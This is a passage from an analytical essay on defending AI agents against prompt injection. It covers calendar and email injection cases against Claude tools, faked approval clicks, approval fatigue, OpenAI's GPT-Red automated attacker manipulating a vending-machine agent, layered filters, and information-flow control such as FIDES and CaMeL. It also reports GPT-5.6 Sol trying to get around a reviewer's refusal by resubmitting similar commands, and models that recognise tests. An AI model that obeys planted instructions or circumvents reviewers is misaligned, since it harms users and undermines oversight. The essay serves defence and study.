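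In LayerX's test, the user asked Claude to check her latest calendar events and take care of them. Claude read the attacker's event through one extension, then used another, which could run commands, to follow the instructions in it. The extensions ran with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. This was a request-triggered attack, like EchoLeak.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the software as a local development tool and pointed out that the victim must have deliberately installed the extensions and allowed them to run without prompts. It said users should take the same care as with any third-party software. In a statement quoted in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, it added that the user's "configuration choices" and the computer's existing controls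 define the security boundary.

LayerX disagrees about what the user had agreed to, and argues in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that calendar data should never pass automatically to a tool that runs code unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once. Roy Paz, who led the research, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI products need deep access to be useful, but their makers do not accept responsibility when that access leads to harm. He wants agreement on who is responsible for each layer of security.

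CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) noted that nobody disputed the facts. Anthropic is right that a user who installs a tool for running commands and turns off its prompts has accepted that Claude will run commands she does not see. It is much harder to argue that she accepted commands from anyone who can put an event in her calendar. The comparison with third-party software is also weaker than it looks, because ordinary caution protects people from programs that misrepresent what they do, and here both extensions could work exactly as described.

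The danger came from the combination of extensions, which nobody had asked the user to approve. A user with n extensions consents n times, but data can pass from one extension to another in n × (n − 1) ways. Ten extensions allow 90 such routes, and an eleventh adds 20 more. No installation screen could usefully list them all. LayerX's proposal would at least show the user the most dangerous routes, but a single consent given in advance would still cover an attacker's calendar event as well as a colleague's.

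### Approval before each action

An approval prompt comes at a better time, after any planted text has influenced the agent but before the action takes effect. It relies on the user to read the proposed action, understand it and refuse if it is dangerous.

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to an Anthropic engineering post, which uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people gradually stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company acknowledges that most commands are harmless, so careful users would also approve nearly everything, and the approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous commands users approve.

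To test how often people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic changed only the displayed text, so approving the command did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

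The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have clicked more freely than usual. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to justify making the classifier the default. The low stakes do not easily explain why people got worse, since they were the same throughout each session. By contrast, Ho and colleagues found no sign of fatigue among employees in San Diego, who were as likely to finish a repeat training session as their first. Those sessions were at least a month apart, whereas a programmer may face hundreds of permission prompts in a day.

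Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Like the users of Desktop Extensions, they have in effect consented in advance instead of approving each action.

Users are more careful with some questions than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of them presumably just want the code written differently, so this is weak evidence that they are watching for security problems, but it does show that they read plans.

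Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a similar check for its browser agent, which, according to the agent's help page, either blocks a suspicious action or pauses for the user's approval. Anthropic does not regard the classifier as a full substitute for a careful person and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions.

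### Clicks that nobody made

Approval is also useful only if the software can tell that a person gave it. Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, works in websites where the user is already signed in. In April 2026 LayerX showed that another browser extension could send it instructions. Anthropic responded by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, each started by a click on Claude's website. Three of them read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document.

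Manifold Security found that a script could fake this click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check, as The Hacker News (2026) confirmed by examining its code. To exploit this, another extension needed permission to run scripts on Claude's website, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension could do it. The attacker could choose which of the nine tasks ran and when, but could not change their wording.

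By default, the user had to click an approval box before Claude read anything. Users who had turned on "Act without asking" saw no box. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 with the box and 9.6 without it, so it evidently thinks the approval step gives some protection.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026, along with a second weakness that could start Claude for Chrome with its approval prompts off. Anthropic closed the first report because it was already tracking the underlying problem through LayerX's report. It closed the second because only its own software could use that setting, and only for tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. As with Desktop Extensions, Anthropic treated the user's earlier choice as covering what happened later. That position was more reasonable for the second weakness, because outsiders could not reach it directly. The Hacker News found both problems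 still present in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had not released a patch a week later.

In a later case, software answered the approval prompts too. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude on a desktop computer. Researchers at Forever Security used a browser extension to send the tasks and a script to approve each request as it appeared, with nobody watching. They reported no real attacks. A program can be made to reject fake clicks, and Manifold says this would take one line of code in Claude for Chrome, but approval fatigue has no such simple fix.

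### What people can still decide

Administrators still choose which agents to install, which accounts to connect to them and whether the agents may act without asking. If ordinary employees can no longer catch an attack, it may make sense to train these administrators.

The cases give this idea some support. After Manifold's findings, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and remove any browser extension they did not fully trust, either of which would have helped. A user who had never given Claude a tool for running commands was safe from the malicious calendar event. Forever Security has seen personal Claude accounts on its customers' work computers with Dispatch set to connect across devices, a setup that an alert administrator could look for and stop.

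Administrators can also decide more carefully than someone facing her fiftieth prompt of the day, because they can take a week and ask colleagues. One decision can cover a whole company. Garner Health, for example, used central settings to make the Claude Code classifier the default for all 550 of its employees. A bad decision that applies so widely also does more harm.

None of this shows that training would improve administrators' choices, and the San Diego results are a reason not to assume it would. Administrators also depend on the settings and descriptions that vendors give them. According to Ravia, no setting could have prevented EchoLeak, and in one of the ReLeak attacks data left through a sandbox that Microsoft had documented as having no network access. CSO Online describes a wider debate over whether vendors should ship secure products or security chiefs should adjust the settings.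 Training can help only with adjusting settings, and owners of personal agents usually have no administrator.

Users' decisions about what an agent can access are the most likely to remain effective. A person can decide that an agent does not need the finance mailbox, or that it may read public web forms but not send anything out. This can work even if she does not recognise an attack, as long as ordinary software enforces her choice whatever the model outputs. Asking her to approve rare, high-stakes actions may also remain effective, if she can understand what she is approving and the software can verify that the approval came from her.

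Users cannot stop a zero-click attack by judging a stranger's message, heeding a warning banner or checking a link, because they never get the chance to do so. These habits keep whatever value they had against attacks aimed at people, which still occur. Asking users to approve every action gives them a chance to refuse, but Anthropic's testers seldom refused. Consent at installation is still a sensible way to decide whether to trust a tool's maker, but it cannot settle in advance what the tool should do with text from strangers.

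## The case for more resistant models and layered filters

Most companies that sell AI agents rely on the model to resist planted instructions and add filters to catch some of what it misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as layers. Google's security team described similar layers for its Gemini assistant in June 2025, with classifiers, removal of suspicious links and confirmation prompts. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a classifier and a link filter when the EchoLeak attack got past both. The companies don't expect any single layer to stop every attack, but they hope that few attacks can get past every layer.

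### Training the model to resist

The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI proposed in 2024, ranks the sources of text in a model's context by authority. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's requests second, while the results of tool calls have no authority of their own. To teach the ranking, model developers generate examples in which an email or web page contains a stray instruction, and reward the model for finishing the user's task as if the instruction weren't there.

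The model can't simply learn to ignore every instruction it finds in a document. A user who asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page wants it to obey that page, within limits. A worker who tells it to do whatever her manager's email asks gives that email some of her authority, and the model has to judge how much. Ordinary code would struggle to make this judgement, which is a good reason to leave it to the model, but attackers also try to corrupt that judgement.

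Attacks often succeeded against early models with this training. On GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, existing attacks succeeded 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected.

Hand-written examples cover only the attacks their writers thought of. Adversarial training keeps adding new attacks, ideally from an attacker that improves along with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces such an attacker, a language model trained to break other models.

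GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied group of defender models in simulated work settings. Each simulation specified which text the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for each success, and rewarded the defenders for resisting while still completing the user's task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could score perfectly by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red could earn rewards only by finding stronger or more varied attacks.

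OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. *GPT-Red*, the project's technical paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), calls GPT-5.6 the company's "most robust model to prompt injections to date". An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a type of attack in which the attacker's text is disguised as the model's own reasoning. This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the newer model. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

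GPT-Red is a much harder test than the fixed lists of attacks that developers used before. In a replica of an earlier red-teaming contest, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI does not give the public access to GPT-Red.

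### Filters around the model

A program can mark outside text before the model reads it. In 2024 Microsoft researchers proposed spotlighting, a method that alters an entire outside document in a consistent way, such as by replacing every space with an unusual character. The developer then instructs the model never to obey text in that form. Because the mark runs through the whole document, an attacker cannot easily remove it, whereas they could imitate a marker that only closes a quotation. Spotlighting adds little overhead and works with existing models. As with *ASIDE*, though, the model may still obey the marked text.

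Input classifiers, like the one in Copilot, screen outside text for planted instructions. Their designers have to balance missed attacks against false alarms, which is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages. It will flag about 100 harmless messages for every real attack. A company that can't tolerate this can make the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. The classifier is usually a language model too, so, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

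Output filters check what an agent is about to send out, so they need to recognise only a leak, not the attack behind it. OpenAI's Safe Url, as Blockchain News describes it, detects when an agent is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party. It then shows the user exactly what would be sent and requires confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Like Copilot's link filter, it can't stop data from leaving by routes it doesn't cover.

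Another kind of filter checks the agent's actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they run and can refuse them. When OpenAI tested how agents react to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command again. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. A reviewer is evidently more useful when the agent accepts its decisions, so better training strengthens the filters too.

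Finally, vendors keep attacking their own products after release. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent, then patches them before criminals can exploit them. The models and most of the filters run on the vendor's servers, so one repair protects every customer. Repairs aren't always quick, as ReLeak's Bing flaw showed.

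Layering defences can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks if the layers fail independently. For example, if a classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model obeys 5% of those that reach it, and an output filter misses 20% of the resulting leaks, then 0.1% of attacks succeed (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20). But the same trait may help an attack get past more than one layer. The businesslike tone that got Aim Labs' email past Copilot's classifier presumably also made the model more likely to obey it.

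Anthropic's results are mixed. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when a persistent attacker targeted Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer through its screen, extra safeguards only cut the attack success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the later Claude Opus 5, ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as putting the rate at "~0" when a well-aligned model, injection probes and Claude Code's auto mode work together. The two results come from different products as well as different models, so the improvement may partly reflect the easier setting.

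### Why product makers prefer this approach

Layered defence suits companies that sell general-purpose agents because nobody has to specify in advance what the agent will do. A stricter design may need a developer to list the permitted actions for each task, or to decide which data may reach which tool. That is feasible for an agent that only issues refunds, but much harder for one that answers email, books flights and edits spreadsheets. A more resistant model can handle all of these tasks, as well as ones its makers never considered.

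Customers can also replace an old model with a new one and keep the same tools and accounts, and recent replacements have brought large gains. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time on OpenAI's tests with indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-test report published with the new model on 3 September, reported a failure rate of 0.21%, about an eighteenth as high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that that model, the leader in late 2025, failed 4.7% of the time against a single strong attack, though on a different test.

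Rules about actions also largely miss the harm an agent can do by passing on false information. Suppose an attacker's email claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, and an agent includes this in a summary for the worker who pays the bills. The agent has called no forbidden tool and leaked nothing. The summary is supposed to depend on the emails, so a rule about where data may flow would allow it. The worker then pays the attacker herself. A sufficiently sceptical model could warn her that the claim comes from an unfamiliar address.

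OpenAI tested whether Dots, its always-on personal agents, would check the evidence and stay within the user's authorisation when notifications encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions. It recorded no failures in 151 invented tasks. The test was small and run by the product's maker, but it covers a problem that the other approaches mostly leave for the reader of the summary to catch.

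### Results from recent system cards

Companies often lead with their results on direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Zero-click attacks are indirect, so the table covers only indirect attacks. Failure rates on the two types can differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks and 75 times as often on indirect ones. The Claude figures are from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan, named in two rows, is a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. NIST, the American standards agency, has worked with it and several AI companies on a study of one such contest.

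| Model or agent | Test | Attempts | How far the attacker could adapt | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Average per attempt | Saw responses and tried again | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | 15 per scenario | Not at all; fixed set | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Dots (GPT-6 Astra) | 16,600 attack emails among ordinary ones | One per email | Knew the agent's rules | None | OpenAI |
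| Dots (GPT-6 Astra) | 100 emails, each refined repeatedly | 2,638 in total | Knew the rules and saw each response | None | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | Not at all; fixed set | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding tasks | 200 per scenario | Adapted its attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

GPT-6 Astra's two results differ only partly because one counts single attempts and the other allows fifteen. The chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts is never more than fifteen times the average chance per attempt, so Astra's 8.5% rate over fifteen attempts implies at least 0.57% per attempt, nearly three times the rate against GPT-Red. OpenAI trained Astra with the same method that produced GPT-Red, and a model may well do better against a familiar attacker. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI, which makes 8.5% the more informative figure, even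 though those attackers had no chance to adjust to Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same set was 27.0%, so the improvement extends beyond OpenAI's own attacker.

The Dots tests are the closest to an attack triggered by a message's arrival. In the larger test, OpenAI sent each of 100 simulated agents 500 emails, including 166 from GPT-Red designed to make the agents disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of these attacks succeeded. In the smaller test, GPT-Red had about 26 attempts to improve each email, and the attacks still failed.

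Attacks could still succeed even though none did in the test. If n independent attempts all fail, a common rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 0.11% for 2,638 attempts. But successive versions of one email are far from independent. If each of the 100 emails counts as one trial, the test rules out only success rates above roughly 3% for an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI's human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI changed its confirmation rules in response.

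Claude Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Its 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark looks much better than GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, but the figures are comparable only if both companies used the same version of the benchmark and similar safeguards. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, did at least as well on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* of 22 September 2026.

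The trend is good, but new releases do not all benefit equally. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October. Its failure rate of 2.87% is more than thirteen times Astra's, if OpenAI used the same test for both. A business that chooses a smaller model to save money may give up much of the protection. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it acknowledged that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) and tightened their refusals to compensate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra more often shows signs of knowing that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may resist attacks better there than in an ordinary inbox, which would make the published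 rates too optimistic.

TechRepublic cautions that such percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in real use. Most real attackers are surely weaker than GPT-Red. But they can send one successful email to many people, and everyone whose agent runs on the same model may be vulnerable to it until the vendor responds.

### The risk that remains

The companies do not promise complete protection. In December 2025 OpenAI said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which Narisetty and colleagues quote as evidence that the industry has accepted the limits of what a model can do. They conclude that this kind of defence reduces the number of incidents but does not cap it. This matters most to organisations that cannot tolerate even one incident, such as a bank or a hospital.

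Anthropic's system card discloses that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the problem as text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that call for new methods. The weakness could be a side effect of the instruction hierarchy, because the more weight a model gives to the user's message, the more an attacker gains by getting text into it.

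The weakness can also matter in zero-click attacks, even though pasting requires a person. A developer might write an unattended support agent so that each new ticket reaches the model as a user message, which would give the stranger who wrote the ticket a user's authority. Developers can avoid this by passing tickets to the model as tool results, if they know the difference matters.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises organisations to plan for attacks that succeed. He considers marking, training and monitoring useful for making such attacks rarer, but suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

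OpenAI made a decision of this kind when it launched Dots. It knew of vulnerabilities it had not yet fixed, but judged the launch acceptable because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, were often hard to reproduce, and depended on either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several channels. That judgement may be sound, but an attacker can wait for a user who gives permissive instructions, and people who buy an agent to save trouble have good reason to give them.

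## The case for tracking where data came from

Even if a model resists attacks well, the outcome depends on how it interprets each message. Information-flow control gives the final decision about a tool call to ordinary code instead. Software around the model records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and the code checks this record before running the call. The code does not search the text for signs of an attack, so rewording an email does not help an attacker pass this check.

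The method is about fifty years old. Its inventors wanted to protect files on shared computers and ran into several of the problems that agent developers now face.

### Labels on shared computers

Ordinary access control decides whether a user may open a file, but it does not track where the contents go afterwards. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is trustworthy, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor runs with Dick's access, which it uses to secretly copy Tom's file and give Harry permission to read the copy. A hijacked agent misuses the worker's access in much the same way.

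*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gives every piece of data a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which others. The simplest version has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and its only rule is that confidential information may not flow into an unconfidential file. When a program combines data from two classes, the result belongs to their join, the least restrictive class that still respects the limits on both. For instance, a summary of someone's medical and financial records may go only where both kinds of information may go. Under reasonable assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which every pair has a join.

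Denning also pointed out that if each operation respects the flow rules, any sequence of operations does too, so a program can check operations one at a time. This suits agents because nobody knows in advance which tools they will call.

Denning's examples mostly concern secrecy. Kenneth Biba, who worked on military systems in the same decade, applied similar controls to integrity, which concerns whether data is fit to rely on. As Sandhu explains it, low-integrity information should not flow into high-integrity files, but the reverse is acceptable. In one variant of Biba's model, a program may read low-integrity data, but its level then drops to match, and it can no longer change anything above that level. Biba considered this awkward in practice. A program could lock itself out of its own work by reading the wrong file and would then have to be restarted, and the same can happen to an agent.

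The same mathematics applies to secrecy and integrity, although they look like opposites. If low integrity goes at the top of the ordering, data may flow only upwards in both cases, so a single lattice can handle both. Public, trusted data sits at the bottom and may go anywhere, while secret, untrusted data sits at the top.

### Labels for agents

Costa and colleagues attach both kinds of label to everything an agent handles. The integrity label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted, so the join of T and U is U.

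The confidentiality label can also have two values, public and secret, but a list of permitted readers is more useful in an office. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. The join is the intersection of the two lists:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a summary of both. The summary might reveal to A or D something from the document they may not read. Each new source can shorten the list of permitted readers but never lengthen it.

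The software that runs the tools attaches the labels, usually based on where the data came from. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Parts of a single result can also have different labels. The body of an email is untrusted because its sender wrote it, but a timestamp that the mail system added may be trusted.

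A trusted label means only that, as far as the system knows, no outsider could have written or altered the data, which may still be false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes information that influenced an agent's action from evidence that supports the action. For instance, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it.

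### How FIDES decides on a tool call

Costa and colleagues built FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) at Microsoft to test these ideas. It wraps the ordinary agent loop in code that labels data, passes the labels on and checks them before each tool call.

At the start of a task, the context holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request, which FIDES normally treats as trusted and public. Each tool result arrives with its labels. The context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it.

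The model then produces its next response from the whole context. Nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the response, so FIDES assumes that all of them did and gives the response the label of the whole context, a method called taint tracking. One untrusted email among a hundred trusted messages is enough to make every later tool call untrusted. Sandhu likewise recommends assuming that any flow a conventional program could cause actually happens if we don't know what the program does. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which FIDES does not use. That method finds a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar response, then generates the response again from only those messages.

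Before running a tool call, the code compares the call's labels with a policy for that tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the two main policies "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. It can also require particular arguments to be trusted. For an email tool, a developer might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body, since people often want to send summaries of text that strangers wrote.

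The permitted-flow policy allows data to go only to people who are already allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, the policy requires R ⊆ S. Everyone can read a public web page, so only public data may go there.

Permitted flow limits the harm from a hijacking but does not stop it. An attacker might make the agent send a pointless message to the worker's manager, but not one containing data the manager is not allowed to see. Trusted action lets the user share a confidential document with someone new, which permitted flow would forbid. The reasoning is that no outsider has influenced the context, so the request must reflect what she wants. Security researchers call this robust declassification. For tools that send data out, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either policy, though a stricter organisation could require both.

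These rules also catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet authorised to see them, has emailed to ask about them. After the agent reads both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it cannot reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply. Without these rules, a model that resisted every planted instruction might still have told Marco the figures to be helpful.

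### A hostile email, with and without labels

In the earlier example, a worker asks an agent to summarise her project emails and send the summary to her manager. Suppose the search finds three emails. Two come from colleagues, who also sent them to the manager. The third comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to send confidential mail to an outside address.

If the model in a basic agent follows the stranger's instruction, the program sends the mail, because it has no way to distinguish that call from the one the worker wanted.

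If the same agent has labels and checks but is otherwise unchanged, the bodies of all three emails are labelled untrusted. Each colleague's email has the worker, that colleague and the manager as its permitted readers, while the stranger's email has only the worker and the stranger. Once all three emails are in the context, the context is untrusted and its only permitted reader is the worker. The model may still follow the planted instruction and propose emailing the outside address, but the code blocks the call however persuasive the stranger's email is. The call fails the trusted-action policy because the context is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-flow policy because the attacker is not a permitted reader.

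But the code also blocks the summary, because the model proposes that email in the same untrusted context and the manager is no longer a permitted reader either. Without the stranger's email, the summary could have gone out under the permitted-flow policy, because the manager had received both of the other emails. So the stranger can't steal anything but can stop the agent from finishing its work, just by writing to the worker about her project. Biba worried about the same problem in programs, which could lose the ability to act because of something they read.

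### Two models and hidden variables

The remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed doing this with two models and a controller. The "privileged" model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The "quarantined" model reads that text but has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes data between them.

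Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text in a variable and returns only the variable's name. The privileged model then instructs the controller to have the contents of that variable summarized. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary in a second variable, and again returns only the name. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show the user the contents of the second variable, so it directs the whole task without receiving any of the email's text.

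Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. The attacker then controls a model that has no tools and whose output goes into a variable the privileged model cannot read. If the privileged model received that output as free text, the text could carry a new planted instruction and defeat the separation between the two models.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through.

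FIDES uses the same arrangement but hides less. When a tool returns a result, the software hides only the parts that would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, the main model might see when each email arrived, but only a variable name in place of its text. It can send a variable to an isolated model for processing. It can also view the variable's contents itself, but then the context takes on that variable's label and later actions face stricter limits.

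To summarise the project emails with FIDES, the main model runs the email search. The software puts the text of the three emails in variables, so the main model's context stays trusted. The main model then calls the isolated model to summarise the variables. The isolated model reads the stranger's instruction, but it cannot send anything. The software stores the summary in another variable, which it labels untrusted.

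The main model then proposes an email to the manager with the summary variable as its body. The software checks the call before it sends the message. The main model chose the call in a trusted context, and the recipient came from the worker's request and, if necessary, the company directory. The policy allows an untrusted message body, so the software sends the email. The stranger's instruction never entered the main model's context, so the model did not propose an email to the outside address.

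If the company required both policies, the summary would still be blocked here, because including the stranger's email made the worker the summary's only permitted reader. Someone would have to approve the summary or leave the stranger's email out of it.

The stranger can still influence what the summary contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. A false claim about a supplier's bank account would reach the summary in the same way. A developer could prevent this by requiring the message body to be trusted as well, but the agent could then never send a summary of anyone's email. FIDES protects the choice of action and recipient much better than the accuracy of the text.

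### Why a yes-or-no answer carries less risk

Hidden variables work well when the user's request determines the agent's steps in advance. The agent can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, and only the isolated model has to read them to write a summary. But suppose the worker asks the agent to read her latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model cannot choose the next step without knowing whether any email does.

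The main model could read the emails itself, but that would expose it to any instructions planted in them. FIDES lets it ask the isolated model a yes-or-no question instead. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a specified format, ensures that the isolated model can only answer yes or no. The main model reads only that answer. If it is yes, the main model has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into a fixed form, then passes the form to the calendar tool as a hidden variable.

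An attacker who controls the isolated model can make it give the wrong answer, but a yes-or-no answer cannot contain an instruction to forward the worker's mail. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and about 1.6 bits for a choice among three actions, while free text has no such limit. FIDES records the type of each answer alongside its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted text. This amounts to endorsement, which means treating a piece of untrusted data as trusted from then on. Willison had made a similar exception for answers from a fixed set of categories.

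Even a one-bit answer can do damage. A false "yes" about whether an invoice is genuine could cost a company a great deal of money, while a false "yes" about a meeting only puts an unwanted event in a calendar, which anyone could have done by requesting a meeting. Limiting the size of each answer also does little to limit the total information passed during a long task, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

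Garby and colleagues also object that nobody looking at a run can tell whether such an answer was a harmless exception or a real leak. They prefer to make every endorsement an explicit instruction in the agent's program, where a reviewer can find it.

### Plans written as code

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the separation between models further. According to Garby and colleagues, its privileged model writes a program to carry out the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the labels of the data in it, while a quarantined model handles untrusted text. CaMeL is more flexible than a fixed loop because the privileged model can write whatever sequence of steps the request needs. But Kolluri and colleagues note that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas the main model in FIDES can choose to look at a result and accept the restrictions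 that follow.

CaMeL combines two protections that Garby and colleagues distinguish. Separating the models prevents an attacker from choosing the agent's actions, and information-flow control prevents the attacker's data from reaching places where it could do harm. An agent needs both. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a client's email. The main model can plan this correctly without seeing the address, but if an attacker wrote the email, the report will go to the attacker. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would prevent this. Willison has since added a note to his proposal saying that the CaMeL paper identified a potential flaw in it and described a much more evolved system.

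*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the isolated model keep its tools. This secondary agent may call them freely until it reads untrusted data, after which the labels restrict it. In one example, text from a suspicious website changes the integrity label of everything the agent does next, and its attempt to write somewhere that requires the user's own authority fails with an error. A secondary agent that has read nothing untrusted can still do useful work, but because the design relies on the labels alone, there is no second barrier if a label is wrong.

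### What the rules guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine recording the exact sequence of tool calls that an agent made, and then repeating the same calls with different secrets in the company's files. Explicit secrecy means that everything public would come out the same both times. In symbols, let g be the combined effect of the calls on the stored data, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two versions of the data differ only in their secrets. Then

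if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

If this holds, no tool call has copied secret data into a public place. The result does not depend on how the model behaves, so it applies even if an attacker completely controls the model.

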